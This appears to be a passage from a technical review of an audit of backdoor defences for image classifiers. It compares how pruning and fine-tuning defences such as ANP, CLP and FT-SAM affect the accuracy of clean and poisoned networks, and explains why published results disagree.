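FT-SAM, which shrinks unusually large weights while retraining the network, was clearly the best. It left an ASR of 23.98 percent for Narcissus, 22.40 percent for Adap-Blend and less than 6 percent for every other attack. It lowered accuracy by 1.77 points on average, about as much as ANP (1.87) and CLP (1.95). The other four fine-tuning methods did worse on average than ANP and CLP. Three of them left Blend, which both pruning methods had removed, at an ASR of 99 percent or more.

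FT-SAM can adjust every channel instead of keeping or removing each one, so it does not need an accurate ranking. On ImageNet200 it reduced the attack success rate to 0.66 percent for WaNet and 0.68 percent for the input-aware attack, where CLP had left 99.78 and 84.49 percent. Those backdoors were therefore removable, and CLP probably failed because of how it selects channels in that architecture.

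But FT-SAM left AdvDoor at 98.90 percent on ImageNet200 and Narcissus at 83.37 percent, and CLP also missed both. Since the two methods target large weights in different ways, their shared failure suggests weight size is a poor marker for backdoors whose triggers imitate the target class, at least in that network.

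## How the threshold is chosen and what pruning costs a clean network

A defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor will often prune a clean one, but most papers measure lost accuracy only on backdoored networks. *TARE* also measures how much accuracy clean networks lose under the same defences. For ANP, the loss depends heavily on how the defender chooses the pruning threshold.

### A clean twin for every poisoned network

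The researchers train networks in pairs that share an architecture, random seed and training schedule. For one network, 10 percent of the training images carry a trigger. The other is trained on almost no poisoned images, in most pairs ten out of 50,000, because the researchers use BackdoorBench, whose code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero.

A twin counts as clean only if its attack success rate (ASR) is below 5 percent. The BadNets twins scored under 1 percent. Ten Blend images were enough to plant a partial backdoor, with an ASR of 11 to 16 percent, so each Blend twin was trained on only one such image. As a check, the researchers bypassed the restriction and trained 15 twins with no poisoned images. Using these twins changed the average accuracy loss from three other defences by at most 0.35 points.

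They then apply the same defence to both networks and compare four accuracies. The table shows ANP's results for eleven pairs of PreActResNet-18 networks, with BadNets as the attack. The accuracies after pruning follow from the reported losses, with small differences due to rounding.

| | Accuracy before ANP (%) | Accuracy after ANP (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 91.64 | 85.14 | 6.50 |
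| Clean twin | 93.71 | 91.22 | 2.49 |
| Twin's lead | 2.06 | 6.07 | |

ANP lowered ASR to 5 percent or less in all eleven poisoned networks. A paper would normally report the 6.50-point drop, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.73 to 7.27, as the loss caused by ANP. The twin's loss, called the "tare" after the container weight that a scale subtracts, measures how much ANP reduces performance in a network that had no backdoor to remove. Its interval is much wider, from 0.39 to 4.60 points.

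The 4.01-point difference between the two accuracy losses may not be due to removing the backdoor. The poisoned network also started 2.06 points lower, and a lower starting accuracy can itself change how much accuracy a defence removes. *TARE* tested this by weakening clean networks in two ways. Networks trained with some wrong labels lost less accuracy to the defences than their unweakened counterparts, because retraining repaired part of the damage, but networks trained on fewer images did not. Since the effect depends on what lowered the starting accuracy, *TARE* reports the two losses side by side and does not use one to correct the other.

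Training details can also distort the comparison between pruning and fine-tuning. For WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack, BackdoorBench schedules the first cut in the learning rate for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so the cut never takes effect. This leaves the networks undertrained, and fine-tuning improves them whether or not they have a backdoor. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the WaNet twins by 1.99 points under this schedule but lowered it by 0.51 points under a normal one. ANP, which does not retrain the weights, lowered their accuracy under both schedules.

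### Using the trigger to choose ANP's threshold

After learning the masks, BackdoorBench's version of ANP tries a series of thresholds and measures each pruned network on test data. Among the thresholds that reduce accuracy by less than 10 percent of its original value, it keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate. A real defender cannot choose a threshold this way, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

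On a clean twin, this rule chooses the threshold based on noise. The BadNets twins had an ASR of 0.66 to 0.90 percent before pruning, so differences in ASR between thresholds reflect a few chance errors. The rule pruned nothing in one twin and lowered accuracy by 8.84 points in another. The average loss of 2.49 points therefore partly reflects where those errors fell.

The researchers also applied a rule that doesn't use ASR and prunes as much as possible within the same 10 percent limit on lost accuracy. They had saved the results for every threshold, so they could compare the rules on the same networks. The number of networks whose ASR fell to 5 percent or less, shown in the last column, is the same for both rules.

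| Attack | Twin's loss, threshold chosen by ASR | Twin's loss, ASR unseen | Backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.49 | 6.44 | 11 of 11 |
| WaNet | 1.78 | 6.79 | 8 of 8 |
| Blend | 3.86 | 5.95 | 6 of 8 |
| LF | 3.25 | 5.20 | 5 of 5 |
| Bpp | 4.28 | 6.55 | 5 of 5 |

The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on poisoned networks, but in only 35 of 110 on twins. Using the test ASR to choose the threshold therefore did little to exaggerate ANP's ability to remove backdoors, but mainly hid the harm ANP does to a clean network. BackdoorBench's overall rating does not measure this harm either, since it uses only the poisoned networks. In the audit's runs, ANP had the second-highest average rating of eight defences.

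The 6.44-point loss is not a fixed property of ANP, because the second rule prunes up to the limit, about 9.4 points for these twins, which makes a large loss almost inevitable. The rule also uses accuracy on the test set. A real defender would have to use a smaller set of clean images, which would make the limit less precise.

### A tighter limit and a fixed share

A stricter limit on accuracy loss preserves more accuracy but can leave the backdoor in place. In trials with their own code, the researchers planted BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18 networks and let ANP reduce accuracy by at most two points, measured on the defender's own clean images. ANP reduced accuracy by 2.00 points on average, but the average ASR was still 51 percent, and only 3 of 14 networks ended with an ASR of 5 percent or less.

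Removing a fixed 20 percent of each network cleared the backdoor from 5 of 8 networks, with an average accuracy loss of 7.67 points, and destroyed 2 of the 8. Because a destroyed network can also have a low attack success rate, a removal counts as successful in the audit only if accuracy stays within 20 points of its starting value.

*TARE* seems to treat this trial as a test of the original ANP rule, but the trial removed a fixed 20 percent, whereas Wu and Wang's threshold, a fixed mask value, removed only about 5 percent of a ResNet-18. The two destroyed networks are good evidence against removing a fixed 20 percent, but weaker evidence against the original threshold.

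### What CLP costs a clean network

The audit also tested CLP with BackdoorBench's supplied settings. The table covers the seven attacks whose twins passed the 5 percent test. FTrojanNN hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, and Refool adds a reflection to the image.

| Attack | Twin's loss (points) | Poisoned network's loss (points) | ASR at most 5% in at least half the networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
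| BadNets | 0.74 | 1.82 | No |
| Blend | 1.32 | 1.19 | No |
| LF | 0.96 | 1.85 | No |
| FTrojanNN | 0.73 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Refool | 1.15 | 0.78 | No |
| WaNet | 0.96 | 2.34 | Yes |
| Bpp | 1.54 | 1.41 | Yes |

CLP lowers a clean network's accuracy far less than ANP does, but it failed against four of the seven attacks. For Blend, Refool and Bpp, the clean twin lost slightly more accuracy than the poisoned network. The twins' losses mean that CLP removed useful channels from clean networks.

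A different threshold might have worked better. BackdoorBench's CLP module lets users set a single value of $u$ or a range to sweep, but its documentation gives no default for either. The module loads the backdoor test data and reports ASR and accuracy, so anyone who runs the sweep and keeps the value with the lowest ASR is using the trigger to choose the threshold, as BackdoorBench's ANP does. The documentation also says CLP prunes based on an estimate of TAC, which could mislead users because the Lipschitz bound can track TAC poorly.

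### Why the published figures disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table compares their settings for all-to-one BadNets on CIFAR-10.

| | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues | *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* | *TARE*, using BackdoorBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | PreActResNet-18 |
| Images poisoned | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
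| Training epochs | 200 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Clean images for ANP | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,500 |
| ANP threshold | Mask value of 0.2 | Tuned for each attack | Default settings | Lowest test ASR within accuracy limit |
| ASR after ANP | 0.45% | 5.40% | 1.06% | At most 5% in all 11 networks |
| ASR after CLP | Not tested | 1.38% | 49.02% | Above 5% in most networks |

ANP's results against BadNets agree fairly well, apart from the audit's trial with the two-point limit. CLP's results disagree, with ASRs of 1.38 and 49.02 percent after pruning. Differences in clean data cannot explain this gap, because CLP uses none. The poisoning rate explains little of it, since Zheng and colleagues measured 6.42 percent at the 5 percent rate used in the later study. The initial ASR does not explain it either, since both attacks started at 100 percent, although backdoors with the same ASR can differ in how firmly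 the network has learned them.

An overly cautious threshold is also an unlikely explanation, because CLP lowered accuracy by 4.14 points in the later study and 0.40 points in the original. In the later study, it evidently removed more of what mattered for ordinary images and less of what mattered for the backdoor. CLP probably ranked the channels differently in the two networks, but this is conjecture because neither paper lists the channels removed.

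The training recipe may be responsible. The audit provides direct evidence that the recipe can determine whether a defence works, though only for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with the same settings, the average ASR was 1.5 percent on BackdoorBench's BadNets networks and 36.9 percent on the researchers' own. BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while the researchers had used 40 epochs at 0.1. ASR after fine-tuning fell to 2.0 percent when they copied BackdoorBench's recipe and to 13.2 percent when they copied only the learning rate.

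These follow-up tests used three networks per recipe and did not include CLP. ANP pruned nothing under either recipe because of the two-point limit. There is therefore good evidence that the recipe matters for some defences, but it is only plausible that the recipe explains CLP's results.

Chance differences between training runs could also be large. With the attack, recipe and threshold rule fixed, ANP removed the Blend backdoor from six of eight networks and failed on the other two, so a study that trained a single network could report either outcome. This may help explain why published ASRs for Blend after ANP range from 0.33 to 97.24 percent. CLP's results could vary just as much, because one extra outlier can greatly change what it removes. Chance therefore remains a possible cause of the gap between 1.38 and 49.02 percent.

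The results for all-to-all attacks seem to contradict each other partly because the triggers differ. Wu and Wang reported 0.86 percent for an input-aware attack, and Zheng and colleagues reported 86.22 percent for BadNets. Neither paper's main comparison includes the other's attack. ANP succeeded against the input-aware attack, so all-to-all labels alone do not defeat it.

Both studies gave ANP 500 clean images, so the amount of clean data does not explain the difference either. Zheng and colleagues tuned ANP's threshold for each attack, but pruning still lowered the BadNets network's accuracy by 4.31 points. ANP therefore pruned useful channels and missed enough backdoor channels for the attack to survive. The trigger, the training recipe or an unlucky run could each be the reason, and the published results do not show which.

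Coding errors are another documented source of disagreement. The audit's first version of ANP swapped the weights on the clean and perturbed losses, drew the random perturbation only once, masked too much of the batch normalisation and pruned a fixed share of the network. Correcting all four errors reduced the reported accuracy drop from 8.3 to 2.0 points. Other studies may contain similar undetected errors.

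### What flagged channels tell a defender

Both methods can flag channels in clean networks, so a list of suspect channels is little evidence of a backdoor. If a method flags channels equally often in clean and backdoored networks, a defender who estimated a 1 percent chance of a backdoor should keep that estimate after seeing the list.

The accuracy lost to pruning may not help a defender tell a poisoned network from a clean one. When ANP's threshold is chosen without using the attack success rate (ASR), the clean counterparts of the BadNets networks lose 6.44 points of accuracy. The poisoned networks lost 6.50 points under the rule that uses ASR, and the two rules usually choose the same threshold for poisoned networks. A defender should therefore expect a loss of about 6.5 points in both cases.

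A defender who has clean networks trained in the same way as the suspect one could compare them with it, but ANP's results vary a great deal. Under BackdoorBench's threshold rule, replacing one BadNets network with another trained in the same way changed the accuracy after ANP by 3.20 points on average and by up to 8.97.

Pruning every network as a precaution is possible, but most of the cost then falls on clean networks. If a share $p$ of networks has a backdoor, *TARE* gives the expected loss as

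$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}} + p\,c_{\text{poisoned}},$$

where the two costs are the losses on clean and poisoned networks. For CLP and BadNets, with one backdoored network in 100, this is $0.99 \times 0.74 + 0.01 \times 1.82 = 0.75$ points, almost exactly the clean network's loss. The benefit is uncertain, since CLP left most of the audit's BadNets networks with an ASR above 5 percent.

Running a detector first would spare most clean networks. Neural Cleanse, for example, repairs a network only if it finds a suspicious trigger. In the audit's trials, it left 10 of 14 clean twins untouched, whereas the twins lost 3.40 points on average when the repair was forced on all of them. BAN could screen networks for ANP in the same way. Even at a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent, clean networks would lose about 0.24 points on average instead of 6.44 if only flagged networks were pruned.
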